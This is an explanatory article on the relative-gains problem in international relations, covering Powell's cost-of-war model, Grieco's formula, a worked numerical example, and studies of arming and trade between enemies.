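# Relative gains and the cost of military force, from Powell's model to artificial intelligence

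## The dispute over relative gains and Powell's answer to it

The problem of relative gains in international relations theory is why a state would reject an agreement that leaves it better off just because another state would benefit more. American scholars of world politics argued about this through the 1980s and early 1990s. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that the answer depends on how much it costs to fight a war.

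In a hypothetical example, two rival states, A and B, are negotiating a trade agreement that would add $30 billion a year to A's national income and $50 billion a year to B's. If the talks fail, neither gains anything. The agreement would make A richer, but B would gain $20 billion more than A every year and could spend the difference on missiles and warships. A's government might reasonably worry that B would use them against A.

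A state's *absolute gain* is what it gets from a deal, compared with having no deal. The *relative gain* is the amount by which one state's gain exceeds the other's. If a deal brings A $30 billion a year and B $50 billion, B has a relative gain of $20 billion a year. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996), an article in *International Journal*, treats absolute gains as direct benefits that one could in theory measure objectively, and relative gains as harder to assess. Course material from the Open University applies the distinction to China and the United States, saying that either government might sacrifice some economic growth, or forgo a gain in trade for fear that the other would improve its security position.

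A's worry makes sense only because of what theorists call *anarchy*, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or prevent attack. Two firms that distrust each other can sign a contract and rely on a court, and neither expects the other to send an army. A and B have no court or police, so A has two things to fear. B might break the agreement, or it might keep the agreement, grow richer, and use its new strength against A. Much of the dispute arose because one school of theorists concentrated on the fear of cheating while its opponents insisted on the fear of attack.

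### Cheating, and how repeated play can deter it

The standard tool for thinking about cheating is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each do best by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). The prison terms below come from *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, an essay for political science students, last updated in 2025.

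| | Second suspect stays silent | Second suspect informs |
|---|---|---|
| **First suspect stays silent** | 1 year each | First 10 years, second goes free |
| **First suspect informs** | First goes free, second 10 years | 5 years each |

Each suspect serves less time by informing, whether the other stays silent (no years instead of one) or informs (five instead of ten). So both inform and serve five years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent. The same reasoning applies to trade, with tariffs in place of confessions. Each state would like to raise its own tariffs while the other keeps its market open, and both end up with tariffs.

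Repetition can change the result. Suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability *p*, and that each will respond to a single betrayal by betraying in every later round. Betrayal then saves one year in the current round but adds four years (five instead of one) in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so with these prison terms the players do at least as well by cooperating when 4*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 1, or *p* ≥ 1/5. Mutual betrayal also remains stable, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

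Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who did most to popularise this reasoning, called the influence of later rounds on present choices the shadow of the future. Axelrod (2000) explains that it can support cooperation even among egoists. His best-known example of a reciprocating strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperation of this kind depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If they know that there will be exactly three rounds, nobody can punish a betrayal in the third, so both defect in that round. Because they will defect in the third round whatever happens in the second, they have no reason to cooperate in the second either, and the same reasoning applies to the first.

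Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied the argument to world politics in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). They held that states can cooperate with no ruler above them when they share some interests, expect to go on dealing with each other, and can identify and punish those who break their word. Keohane and Lisa Martin later wrote that international institutions help by providing information, reducing the cost of making deals and making commitments more credible. Members of this school, known as neoliberal institutionalists, accept anarchy as a fact but deny that it rules out cooperation.

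### Fear of a rival that keeps its word

None of this eases A's other fear, which is that the trade agreement will make B stronger. The threat of retaliation deters B from breaking the agreement, but B may want to keep it because of the strength it gains.

Kenneth Waltz had argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a state that feels insecure has to ask not only whether both sides will gain from a deal but also who will gain more, because the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. The book founded neorealism, also called structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by their position in an anarchic system.

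Joseph Grieco turned this into a direct attack on the institutionalists. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) he argued that they had misconstrued the realist analysis of anarchy, and so had misunderstood why anarchy makes states unwilling to cooperate. He also wrote the realist view down as a formula for how much a state values a deal:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. For A, V is 30 and W is 50, so the deal is worth 30 − 20k. When k is zero, A cares only about its own gain and signs. Once k exceeds 1.5, the deal's value to A is negative and A rejects it, even though it would gain $30 billion a year.

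Grieco expected k to be higher towards an enemy than towards an ally. Open University's *China and the USA* similarly notes that even many realists expect relative gains to matter more when a state faces a powerful and antagonistic rival than when it deals with states that seem less threatening.

### Powell's objection

Powell thought that both camps had set the problem up badly. Institutionalists emphasised the prospects for cooperation and assumed that states focus primarily on absolute gains, while neorealists emphasised the prospects for conflict and assumed that states are largely concerned with relative gains. Existing work generally traced the difference between the theories to these assumptions. But if one assumes that a state minds falling behind, its refusal of deals that leave it behind follows almost directly from that assumption.

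*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* presents Powell's objection through a comparison with economists, who handle a similar problem differently. A firm in a competitive market charges the going price because its customers would go to a competitor if it charged more. A monopolist can restrict output and charge more because its customers have no other seller. Economists assume that both firms aim to maximise profit, and they explain the difference in behaviour by the difference in the market. An economist could instead say that competitive firms like low prices and monopolists like high ones. This would fit every observed price, but it would not help predict what happens when a second seller enters the monopolist's market, because it doesn't connect a firm's tastes to the number of its competitors.

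Grieco's k has the same weakness. It is sensible to say that k rises with hostility, but nothing in the formula makes it rise. An analyst who infers a high k from A's refusal and then uses the high k to explain the refusal is reasoning in a circle. Evidence can't easily decide between the camps on these terms either, because they differ in what they choose to assume. Nor can anarchy explain why concern about relative gains varies, since anarchy, as the essay points out, is constant. There was no government above the United States and Canada, or above the United States and the Soviet Union, yet an American president could be far calmer about Canada growing richer than anyone was about the Soviet Union doing so.

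Powell kept preferences fixed and varied the constraints that states face, above all the cost of war. In his model, each state cares only about its own absolute payoff. The states first make their economic choices and can then fight, so an early gain can matter later.

In the trade deal, A now has no interest in B's income as such. It wants as much as possible for itself over the whole course of its dealings with B, and losing a war would leave it with very little. If B could use its extra $20 billion a year to build an army that conquers A, A may lose far more by signing than it gains from the agreement, so it refuses for the sake of its own absolute payoff. If a war would ruin B even in victory, A can sign and let B have the larger share. A's preferences are the same in both cases, although to an outside observer it would seem to care about relative gains only in the first. Its concern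 for relative gains is now a result of the model, derived from the situation, rather than an assumption.

Fixed preferences are still an assumption, and a real government may want things that Powell left out (Grieco disputed Powell's treatment in a 1993 reply). But predictions now depend less on assumptions about preferences. Someone who wants to predict A's decision can look at armies, budgets and the likely damage of a war, without guessing how much A resents B's success.

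### Effects mistaken for causes

Powell returned to the dispute three years later, in a review of two collections of essays by the leading participants. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, he complained in the review that scholars had been mistaking effects for causes. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security environment, including whether technology and geography favour attackers or defenders. Scholars can assume that states worry about relative gains, but they still have to explain how much.

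In a note to that review, *Anarchy in international relations theory*, Powell (1994) says Grieco's formula could still serve as a "reduced form", a compact equation that summarises the results of a fuller model. On that reading, k would stand in for the cost of war, the military value of the gain and anything else that worries A. Powell thought Grieco was wrong to claim that a state's utility must always contain separate terms for absolute and relative gains. That may be true in a particular model but not in all of them, and Powell took the breadth of the claim as a sign that Grieco did not see his own formula as a summary.

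Powell also offers a partial explanation of how preferences over outcomes (A wants to be rich and safe) became confused with preferences over actions (A wants to refuse this deal). He suggests that the prisoner's dilemma may have had something to do with it, since Keohane and Robert Jervis, another prominent theorist, both relied on it heavily. In a single round of that game, defecting is best whatever the other player does. Anyone who knows what the player wants therefore knows what the player will do, and the two kinds of preference look like one. They come apart when the best action depends on what the other side is likely to do, which is A's position exactly: whether to sign depends on whether B would later attack. (Powell adds that one should not push the distinction too hard, because an outcome in one game may be a policy choice in a larger one.)

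*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* takes from R. Harrison Wagner, a theorist of war and bargaining, the more radical view that the whole vocabulary of absolute and relative gains is confused. It argues that anything important enough to fight over is divisible, and that when two sides divide a fixed good, more for one means less for the other, so all gains are relative. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their contested border. China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted, which the essay counts as a relative loss for India, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

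This argument seems right about how to divide a border but less helpful about whether to sign an agreement. India's result is a loss compared with everything it wanted, but both India and China may well be better off than they would have been without an agreement, if the alternative was more clashes along the frontier. In the trade deal, the $80 billion a year exists only if both states sign. Even if they haggle over the split as bitterly as Wagner would expect, A must still decide whether its share is better than nothing, given what B might do with the rest.

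Powell argues that a state that cares only about its own welfare will refuse an otherwise beneficial deal if a rival could turn its larger gain into a better chance of winning a war, and the cost of war is low enough for the rival to profit from starting one. If war costs too much for that, the same state can accept the deal even though its rival gains more.

To apply this to a real agreement, a state needs to understand what its rival could do more than what its rival is like. A would need to find out how much of the $20 billion a year B could turn into military strength, how much that strength would improve B's chances in a war, and what B would expect to lose by fighting even if it won.

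## How Powell's model works, with a calculation

### What the 1991 game is for

Powell built his 1991 article around what he calls a simple game-theoretic model. Such a model specifies the players, the choices each can make and in what order, and what each gets from every combination of choices. The analyst then looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only its own strategy. Powell could then change the cost of war and see whether the players would still cooperate.

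The article's abstract and secondary accounts such as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explain this logic but do not give the game's moves or payoffs, so they support only an outline of the game. The full article is in volume 85 of the *American Political Science Review*, and David Baldwin reprinted it in a 1993 collection. Broadly, the states trade first and may fight afterwards, so each has to consider the possible war while deciding whether to trade.

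The outcome then depends on whether force is *usable*, meaning that a state would do better by using or credibly threatening force than by leaving things as they are. Powell says that many of the differences between neoliberal institutionalism and structural realism appear as special cases of his model. The institutionalists' optimism fits a world where force is not usable, and the realists' pessimism fits one where it is. So someone can judge a particular deal without first choosing between the two theories.

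Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a short teaching version of the argument, starts from the wealth that trade creates. A government can spend that wealth on schools, parks and health care, or on military technology. A state facing an extremely disadvantageous trade agreement would therefore prefer no trade, because the agreement would shift the military balance against it in the long run. A slightly smaller share of the gains is not enough to make a state refuse to trade, and finding how much smaller it has to be requires a calculation.

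### Why retaliation stops working

The institutionalists relied mainly on the threat of retaliation in later rounds. With the prison terms given earlier, betrayal saves a player one year now but adds four in each later round. If the chance of meeting again is 1/2 each time, the players can expect an average of one later round, so the threat deters betrayal.

But the threat works only if the betrayed player survives to carry it out. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once either player is able to destroy the other. The essay adds that mafias have long understood that killing an opponent prevents him from playing a second round.

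The threat of punishment weakens if betrayal can also eliminate the partner. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and assume that the survivor then does as well as it would have done under continued cooperation. The expected punishment is now 4(1 − *q*)*p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is still the chance of another round. With *p* at 1/2 and *q* at 80%, it comes to 0.8 years, which is less than the one year that betrayal saves, so betrayal is now the better choice even though the players are as patient as before. Any *p* above 5/9 would make cooperation the better choice again, but if elimination is certain, no value of *p* is high enough.

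The same goes for A and B, the two states with the trade agreement, if a war between them would end in the complete victory of one side. If B attacks and wins, A is in no position to cancel the agreement or raise its tariffs. If B attacks and loses, A already has everything B owned, and cancelling the agreement would add nothing to B's losses. Either way A's threat to stop trading has no effect on B's decision, which depends only on B's odds and on the cost of war. (After a limited war, A might survive defeat and could still punish B commercially, so the threat would keep some of its force.)

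Once war costs too much to be worth starting, both states can expect to survive into later rounds, so the reasoning about repeated play applies again. A still has to worry that B will cheat, but the threat of retaliation can deter cheating.

### A worked example

The calculation in this part is this reference's own simplified version of the argument. None of its numbers come from Powell.

A and B each hold 50 of a stake worth 100. The stake is everything a war between them would decide, such as territory and the people and industry on it. They are considering a deal that would give A an extra 4 and B an extra 10, so B's relative gain is 6. After the deal, B chooses whether to attack.

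Without the deal, each side would have a 50% chance of winning a war. *Conversion* means turning an economic or technical gain into a better chance of winning. In this example, each point of relative gain adds 2 percentage points to B's chance, so the deal raises B's chance from 50% to 62% and lowers A's to 38%.

The winner of a war takes the whole stake. Win or lose, each side also bears the *cost of war*, which is everything it expects to lose by fighting, including forces spent, damage suffered and retaliation. For simplicity, this cost is the same for both sides. B's expected result from attacking is 62 minus the cost of war, on top of the 10 it has already received from the deal.

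Valuing a war in this way, as the expected share of the stake minus the cost, is standard. MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) lecture slides on bargaining between states use the same formula, with a stake of one unit and a positive cost for each side. Powell (1996) also uses it in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, but with a different model from his 1991 one. In the 1996 model, two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory, and either can break off the talks and attack.

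B moves last, so we solve the example by starting with B's choice and working back to A's. If B leaves A alone, it keeps its half of the stake, worth 50. It attacks only if 62 minus the cost of war is more than 50, so the cost must be below 12. That number is the *threshold*, the cost of war below which a rival's larger gain makes it worthwhile for the rival to attack.

| | A ends with | B ends with |
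|---|---|---|
| No deal, no war | 50 | 50 |
| Deal, no war | 4 + 50 = 54 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Deal, then war at a cost of 20 each | 4 + 38 − 20 = 22 | 10 + 62 − 20 = 52 |
| Deal, then war at a cost of 5 each | 4 + 38 − 5 = 37 | 10 + 62 − 5 = 67 |

Suppose war would cost 20. B would get 52 by attacking and 60 by keeping the peace, so it keeps the peace. A can foresee this, so it signs the deal, which gives it 54 instead of the 50 it would have without one, even though B gains two and a half times as much.

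If war instead cost 5, B would get 67 by attacking and 60 by keeping the peace, so it would attack. A can foresee this and refuses the deal, because accepting would leave it with 37 rather than 50. Refusing is safe because B's chance of winning then stays at 50%, so any war with a positive cost would leave B with less than the 50 it already has.

A wants the same thing in both situations, and the only difference between them is the cost of war.

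### A promise that B cannot make

When war costs 5, A's refusal leaves both sides worse off. Each ends with 50, while the deal followed by peace would have given A 54 and B 60. B would promise not to attack in order to get the deal. But once A has signed, B can get 67 by breaking the promise or 60 by keeping it, and no court will enforce the promise. Theorists call this a *commitment problem*, a state's inability to bind itself not to use future strength against the other side.

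Powell (2006) later made these problems central to his account of why wars happen. He discusses preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks driven by the advantages of striking first or being on the offensive, and conflicts that arise when states bargain over things that will affect their future bargaining power. In each, large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power can lead to war. The deal in the example fits the third case well, because A is bargaining over 4 points of income, but signing would also lower its chance of surviving a war by 12 percentage points.

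B has two ways to get A to sign, and one is to raise its own cost of attacking. That cost is 5, which is 7 below the threshold, so any arrangement that made B lose another 7 by attacking, such as forfeiting a large deposit, would remove its reason to attack and let A sign.

B could also take a smaller share. Suppose the two states divide the same 14 points so that A gets 6 and B gets 8. B's relative gain is now 2, and its chance of winning rises to only 54%. A war costing 5 would leave B with 49 of the stake instead of 50, so it has no reason to attack. A ends with 56 and B with 58. Both are better off than with no deal, so B has a selfish reason to offer A better terms.

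A's refusal of one division of the gains therefore shows only that the two can't cooperate on those terms at that cost of war. Cooperation is more likely to fail completely when the gains are hard to transfer from one side to the other. A state can divide customs revenue to the nearest dollar, but it can't easily hand over half of what its engineers have learned.

### The general inequality

The example generalises in one step. B's extra chance of winning is the conversion rate multiplied by its relative gain, and what this is worth to B depends on the size of the stake. Starting from an even balance, B attacks if:

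stake × conversion rate × relative gain > cost of war

In the example, the threshold is the left side, 100 × 0.02 × 6 = 12, so the inequality holds at a cost of 5 but fails at a cost of 20. Because the left side is a product, halving any of its three terms halves the threshold, and if any term is zero, B has no reason to attack at any positive cost. For example, if B gained ten times as much as A from a tourism deal but none of that gain helped B win a war, A would have nothing to fear from the difference.

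Powell's 1996 model has a closely related inequality. In that model, war depends on the gap between how the states divide the territory now and how they would expect to divide it by force. When the gap is small, the gains from using force don't outweigh the costs of fighting, and the probability of war is zero. As the gap grows, at least one state becomes willing to fight, and the probability of war generally rises. In the worked example, the gap starts at zero because each side has half of the stake and an even chance of winning. The deal opens a gap by raising B's chance of winning to 62% while B's share of the stake stays at 50%. In the problem of relative gains, A fears that a deal will create such a gap. The 1996 model cannot show this happening because power never shifts in it, which Powell names as a significant limitation.

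When real figures are put into the inequality, the gain and the cost must be measured over the same span of time. The trade agreement in the earlier example paid $30 billion and $50 billion a year, while a war's damage might come all at once. If the stake is a yearly income that the winner keeps for good, B would gain 12 every year. A state that values each year at 90% of the year before would count this as 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120, so a single loss of 20 would not deter it. One solution is to value both the stake and the cost over the whole future. Powell's 1996 model instead counts the cost of fighting in every period from the war onwards, so that he can compare costs and benefits period by period.

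A might still sign a deal that provokes an attack by B if the deal is profitable enough. If the cost of war is 5, the attack takes 12 from A's expected share of the stake and another 5 in war costs, so A refuses only if its own gain from the deal is below 17. A deal that gave A 18 and B 24 would have the same relative gain of 6 and provoke the same attack, yet A would sign because it would end with 18 + 38 − 5 = 51, compared with 50 if it refused. The inequality therefore describes when B attacks, and A refuses only if its gain from the deal is also smaller than its loss from the attack. Few agreements are worth a third of everything a country has, so A is unlikely to face such a deal in practice.

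### What the example implies about Grieco's k

Powell suggested that Grieco's formula could serve as a summary of a fuller model, and the example makes this concrete. In Grieco's formula, the deal is worth 4 − 6k to A, where k is A's sensitivity to the gap. Working backwards from the example gives the k that matches A's results.

If war costs 20, the deal improves A's position by 4, so k is zero. If war costs 5, the deal worsens A's position by 13, so 4 − 6k = −13 and k is about 2.8. If war costs just under 12, A loses nearly 20 by signing and k is close to 4. If war costs nothing, A loses 8 and k is 2.

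As the cost of war falls, k stays at zero until the cost reaches the threshold, then jumps to almost 4, and then declines. It jumps because B goes from certainly not attacking to certainly attacking. It declines because A also bears the cost of war, so a lower cost hurts A less, although never so little that signing becomes worthwhile.

An analyst who measured k while force was not usable would get zero and might conclude that A did not care about relative gains. That estimate would accurately describe A's behavior during the period, but it would be a poor guide to what A would do if the cost of war fell and force became usable.

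### Four questions to ask about a deal

The inequality, plus one factor that the example left out, gives a test with four questions.

1. Who gains more from the deal, and by how much, compared with having no deal?
2. How far could the state that gains more convert the difference into a better chance of winning a war?
3. What would a war cost that state, even if it won?
4. Does attacking bring an advantage of its own?

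Only the size of the stake relative to the cost of war matters, so the stake does not need a separate question. If a war cost twice as much but the winner also took twice as much, the ratio would be the same. The question "What would a war cost?" therefore always refers to the cost relative to what the attacker could win.

The fourth question is about the *offense-defense balance*, which is how much technology and geography favor the attacker or the defender when forces are otherwise equal. The worked example assumes no such advantage. Neither does Powell's 1996 model, in which he notes that it makes no difference which side attacks. If attackers have an advantage, B's chance of winning a war it starts is higher than its relative gain alone would make it, and the threshold rises. An advantage for defenders lowers the threshold.

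The first question involves a comparison with having no deal, so the answer depends on what B can get if A refuses. Suppose that war costs 5 and that B, if A refuses, can make a similar deal with another country, which will give B 7 and A nothing. B's relative gain is then 7 if A refuses and 6 if A signs. If A refuses, B's chance of winning rises to 64%, B attacks, and A ends with 36 − 5 = 31. If A signs, B still attacks, but A ends with 37. A should therefore sign, even though B gains more from the deal than A does and will use the gain against it. If A refused, it would lose its own 4 points without keeping B weak. Governments that withhold a technology often face this situation, because a rival who can't buy it from them may buy it elsewhere or develop it at home.

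The test also applies in both directions, so if A gained more, B would have to ask whether A could attack it. In a deal with several parts, each side may gain more in a different part, and the parts may convert into military strength at different rates. A state that receives less of the income could therefore still gain more military strength.

Nobody will know the conversion rate to the nearest percentage point, but it is often enough to work out how high the rate would have to be for B to attack. At a cost of 20 and with a relative gain of 6, each point of relative gain would have to add more than 3.3 percentage points to B's chance of winning. If even a pessimistic estimate is well below that, A can sign. At a cost of 5, a rate just above 0.8 is enough, and an analyst may be unable to tell whether the deal would lead B to attack.

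### What the simplified version leaves out

In the example B can only attack or do nothing, but real states can bargain until war breaks out and sometimes after. As Powell points out in his 2006 article, fighting usually destroys resources, which leaves less to divide, so both sides would usually have preferred some peaceful division to a war. In the 1996 model, bargaining never ends in war as long as each side knows the other's payoffs. The 67 in the table therefore doesn't mean that B will invade. A stronger B might only threaten to invade, and take a concession. If the cost of fighting is 5, a concession of 7 would satisfy B and leave A with 47, still less than A has without the deal. A therefore still has a reason to refuse the deal, though the danger it fears is as likely to be a demand for a concession as an invasion.

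The example also leaves out A's option to answer B's growing strength by building up its own forces, because the conversion rate is fixed. It also lets each state use its gain twice, once as income to enjoy and once as a source of military strength. This may be right for a discovery that improves both cars and tanks, but it is wrong for money, because a state that spends its gain on weapons cannot spend it on anything else. Game Theory 101's version includes this tradeoff as a choice between schools and weapons.

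Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, analyses a model in which two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms can deter an attack or take territory, but they also influence how the states settle disputed issues. The states can cooperate on those issues by limiting their military competition, but only as far as what Fearon calls a war constraint allows. Fearon derives this constraint from the model rather than assuming it. His approach resembles Powell's in that the danger of attack limits cooperation. It also suggests that a rival's larger gain can hurt a state in peacetime, because the state spends more on arms to keep up and settles its disputes on worse terms.

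The example includes third states only as an alternative supplier for B. They could also join A in resisting an attack, which would lower B's chance of winning and raise its costs. Powell calls the restriction to two states the most significant limitation of his 1996 model, because a traditional argument about the balance of power concerns the coalitions that could form to stop any state from dominating the rest. A government with several rivals also has to compare itself with all of them. If A refuses a deal with B, it stays level with B but loses 4 points against everyone else.

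The speed of the change also matters. In the example, B's chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% before A can do anything. If the gain took fifteen years to show up in B's armed forces, A would have time to notice it, rearm, find allies or leave the agreement. Powell's 2006 argument is about shifts that are both large and rapid, but the inequality includes only their size.

Attitudes to risk can change the result. The example treats a 62% chance of winning 100 as worth exactly 62, but a government that would lose everything in a defeat may value that chance differently. Powell's 1996 model allows for this by letting each additional piece of territory be worth less to a state than the one before. Suppose that B values territory by the square root of its share. Half of the stake is then worth about 71% as much to B as all of it, so B would rather keep half than attack with a 62% chance of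 winning everything, even if war cost nothing. A cautious rival is therefore safer to trade with than the inequality implies, while a reckless one, which values a chance at everything above its expected value, is more dangerous.

The example also assumes that A knows B's costs, which in practice A must guess. In the 1996 model, each state is unsure how willing the other is to use force, and without some such uncertainty there would be no war. Suppose, in the worked example, that A thinks war will cost each side either 20 or 5, and only B knows which. Signing gives A 54 if the cost is 20 and 37 if it is 5, while refusing gives A 50 for certain. Signing is therefore better on average only if A puts the probability that the cost is 20 at more than 13/17, or about 76%. A government that is only 70% confident that its rival won't attack can thus refuse a deal, even if the rival would never have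 attacked.

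## Checking whether a gain can be turned into military power

In the worked example, each point of relative gain added 2 percentage points to B's chance of winning a war, and A did not respond. A real government would have to estimate that rate, which depends on how much of the gain B can put into arms, how long B needs to do so, and how A responds in the meantime.

### Arming in response

James Morrow objected in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?* (1997) that the relative-gains argument leaves out the fact that A can also arm. If a deal makes B more dangerous, A can spend part of its own gain on defence. If any of the gain is left over, A is still better off with the deal.

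On this view, A should refuse only if B's build-up would force A to spend its entire gain. Morrow argued that this requires the gains to be divided very unequally or states to put a large fraction of their gains into the military. He therefore concluded that concern about relative gains should not block trade, even between rivals. He used a formal model to examine whether states can enforce trade agreements, and worked through it for three types of goods.

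To apply the argument to the worked example, suppose that the cost of war is 5, that only new spending on arms affects the odds, and that each point by which B's new arms exceed A's adds 2 percentage points to B's chance of winning. A lead of 2.5 then adds 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 to B on a stake of 100. This equals the cost of war, so A is safe if it keeps B's lead at 2.5 or less.

| B puts into arms | A must spend to prevent an attack | A keeps from its gain of 4 |
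|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | −3.5 |

If B spends half of its gain of 10 on arms, A can deter an attack by spending 2.5 and still be 1.5 ahead. If B spends all 10, A would need to spend 7.5, which is more than the 4 it gained from the deal, so it should refuse the deal. A breaks even if B spends 65% of its gain on arms.

Few governments come close to that. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) puts world military spending at over 2% of world output. If B put 2% of its gain into arms, A would not have to spend anything in reply until B gained 125 from the deal, more than thirty times as much as A.

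Arming in response is still wasteful. When B arms with 5 and A with 2.5, weapons use up more than half of the 14 points the deal created. A ends with 51.5 instead of 54, and B with 55 instead of 60.

The order in which they arm also matters. Suppose A arms first, where B can see it, and spends slightly more than 2.5. If B then spent all 10 on arms and attacked, it would have just under a 65% chance of winning. After paying for the war, it would expect to have slightly less than the 60 it could keep by staying at peace and spending nothing on arms. So A can sometimes deter B for much less than 7.5, because B has to give up its gain to arm. If the gain is a discovery that B can put to civilian and military use at the same time, A again needs to spend the full 7.5.

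Morrow's claim that the conclusion of the relative-gains argument does not follow from its premises seems too strong, since A has to refuse in the last row of the table if it can't arm first. But his reasoning does show that a larger gain for B is a poor reason to refuse unless B would devote an unusual share of it to the military. His reasoning also depends on A being able to buy defence in time, and about as cheaply as B buys the means of attack.

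### How long conversion takes

A government has most reason to care how quickly a gain can be turned into military power when it is already at war, yet governments have often kept trading with the enemy. In *Trade in War*, the political scientist Mariya Grinberg argues that a government considers each product separately, allowing trade if the enemy could not turn the product into military strength before the war ended, or if losing the trade would do lasting damage to the government's own revenue.

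Grinberg divides conversion time into the time needed to arrange the purchase, transport the goods, manufacture something from them, and tax the proceeds. A gun sold across the battle lines needs almost no conversion time, while raw gemstones go through every stage. Firms have to import the stones, set them in jewellery and sell the jewellery abroad, and the government then has to tax the sale and buy weapons with the money.

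Within one supply chain, products closer to the end can be turned into military power faster, so diesel is more dangerous to sell than crude oil. Across supply chains, a product's military purpose is a less reliable guide to how fast this happens. Grinberg points out that wheat becomes bread in less than a day, while a metal bolt takes about twenty-two months to become part of an F-35 fighter. Stockpiles add more delay. An army that already has a month's supply of gunpowder gets no direct benefit from more until the month is over, although its government could resell the extra and buy food for the troops.

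Governments can't measure any of this exactly. They make a rough ranking from what their embassies and industries tell them, and it can be wrong. During the Crimean War, British officials judged trade with Russia to be fairly safe because they assumed that the Russian aristocracy took all the profits and that the state received almost no revenue from it.

The First World War shows how expecting a short war can affect trade with an enemy. Most of the states in it thought it would last about five months. Grinberg recounts that for the first six months Britain let its firms export hemp, flax and tallow to Germany, and licensed imports of German hosiery needles and aniline dyes in return. Britain banned trade in wheat after a month but allowed trade in coal for the first year, although the British navy still ran on coal. At first it even permitted exports of machine guns. Grinberg attributes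 this to the belief that the war would end before Germany could benefit. Some legal trade continued until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice.

In an earlier article on the British policy, *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021), Grinberg found that a product's conversion time determined whether and when the government banned it, and that pressure from domestic interests had only a marginal effect.

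In the Crimean War, trade continued for the other reason, which was that stopping it would have done lasting damage to revenue. Britain depended on Russian flax, hemp, linseed and tallow and could not find another supplier. Russia sent nearly half of its European exports to Britain and could not find another buyer for these goods. Neither government was willing to stop the trade, even as the war grew longer.

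When a deal is made in peacetime, there is no end of a war to set a deadline for converting a gain into military power. A instead needs to know whether it can notice B's build-up and match it before B is ready to attack. If B needs three years to convert its gain and A needs two to respond, A has one year to notice the build-up. If A needs four years to respond, Morrow's remedy would come too late, so A has to judge the risk before signing the deal.

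Peace may also change which goods are most dangerous. Grinberg argues that a government at war worries less about how much the enemy earns than about how soon the enemy can turn those earnings into military power. Over a long peace, B has time to convert almost any gain, so the amount matters more. She argues that importing steel for car factories adds more to an economy than importing finished motorcycles, because the government can tax every stage of manufacturing. An army could use the motorcycles sooner, but the steel might add more to B's strength over ten years.

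### What happens to trade when war breaks out

Levy and Barbieri (1999) found in *Sleeping with the Enemy* that war had no significant effect on trade between enemies in most of the cases they studied. If governments feared every gain that went to an enemy, war should have stopped this trade. The study used an interrupted time-series model to compare trade before and after the outbreak of war for seven pairs of states in the period since 1870. Trade sometimes fell temporarily, but in most cases war had no permanent effect, and trade often increased after the war.

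Levy and Barbieri saw this as a problem for both realists and liberals. Realists expect at least one of the warring states to end trade so that its enemy can't use the gains. Liberals expect the prospect of losing trade to deter war, which makes sense only if war interrupts trade.

Anderton and Carter (2001) pointed out in *The Impact of War on Trade* that seven pairs are a small sample and that none of them was a pair of major powers. When they ran a similar test on a slightly larger group, they found significant disruption to trade, according to a summary in *Rivalries war and trade*. Taylor (2005), in *Collateral Damage*, also estimates that war has large and persistent effects on trade, using data going back to 1870 for almost all countries where data are available. The estimates come from a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their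 economies and the distance between them.

The broader evidence deserves more weight, but wartime trade data are poor. Records for the war years are often missing, and Grinberg notes that scholars have found it acceptable to fill the gaps with zeros, which makes war look more disruptive to trade than it was. Enemies also trade through neutral countries, and the statistics then record the goods as trade with the neutral country.

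Even perfect trade data would not show what governments intended, because trade can collapse when submarines sink ships or merchants can't get insurance, even if governments would have allowed it. The lists of goods that governments banned and permitted are better evidence of what they feared. The British lists suggest that Britain feared some gains much more than others.

### When the smaller state arms more

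Morrow's argument leaves open how much of its gain a state will choose to spend on arms. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin tried to derive this in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (2022). In their model, two countries are at peace in the first period and can trade. Each divides its income between consumption, saving and arms. In the second period, conflict breaks out with a fixed probability. If it does, everything the two countries have produced from their savings goes into a common pool, which they divide according to their arms. In the simplest version, a country with a third of the arms gets a third of the pool.

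The smaller country has less reason to save, because in a conflict it can take part of what the larger one has saved. It therefore saves a smaller share of its income than its rival and puts a larger share into arms. The larger country still has more weapons, but its lead in weapons is smaller than its lead in wealth.

Trade narrows that lead further, because the smaller country gains more from trade in proportion to its size. Suppose one country has nine times the other's resources, and their goods are as easy to substitute for each other as in Garfinkel and colleagues' main numerical example. Their formula then implies that trade raises the larger country's income by about 6% and the smaller country's by about 84%. Even in absolute terms, the smaller country's gain is about 50% larger.

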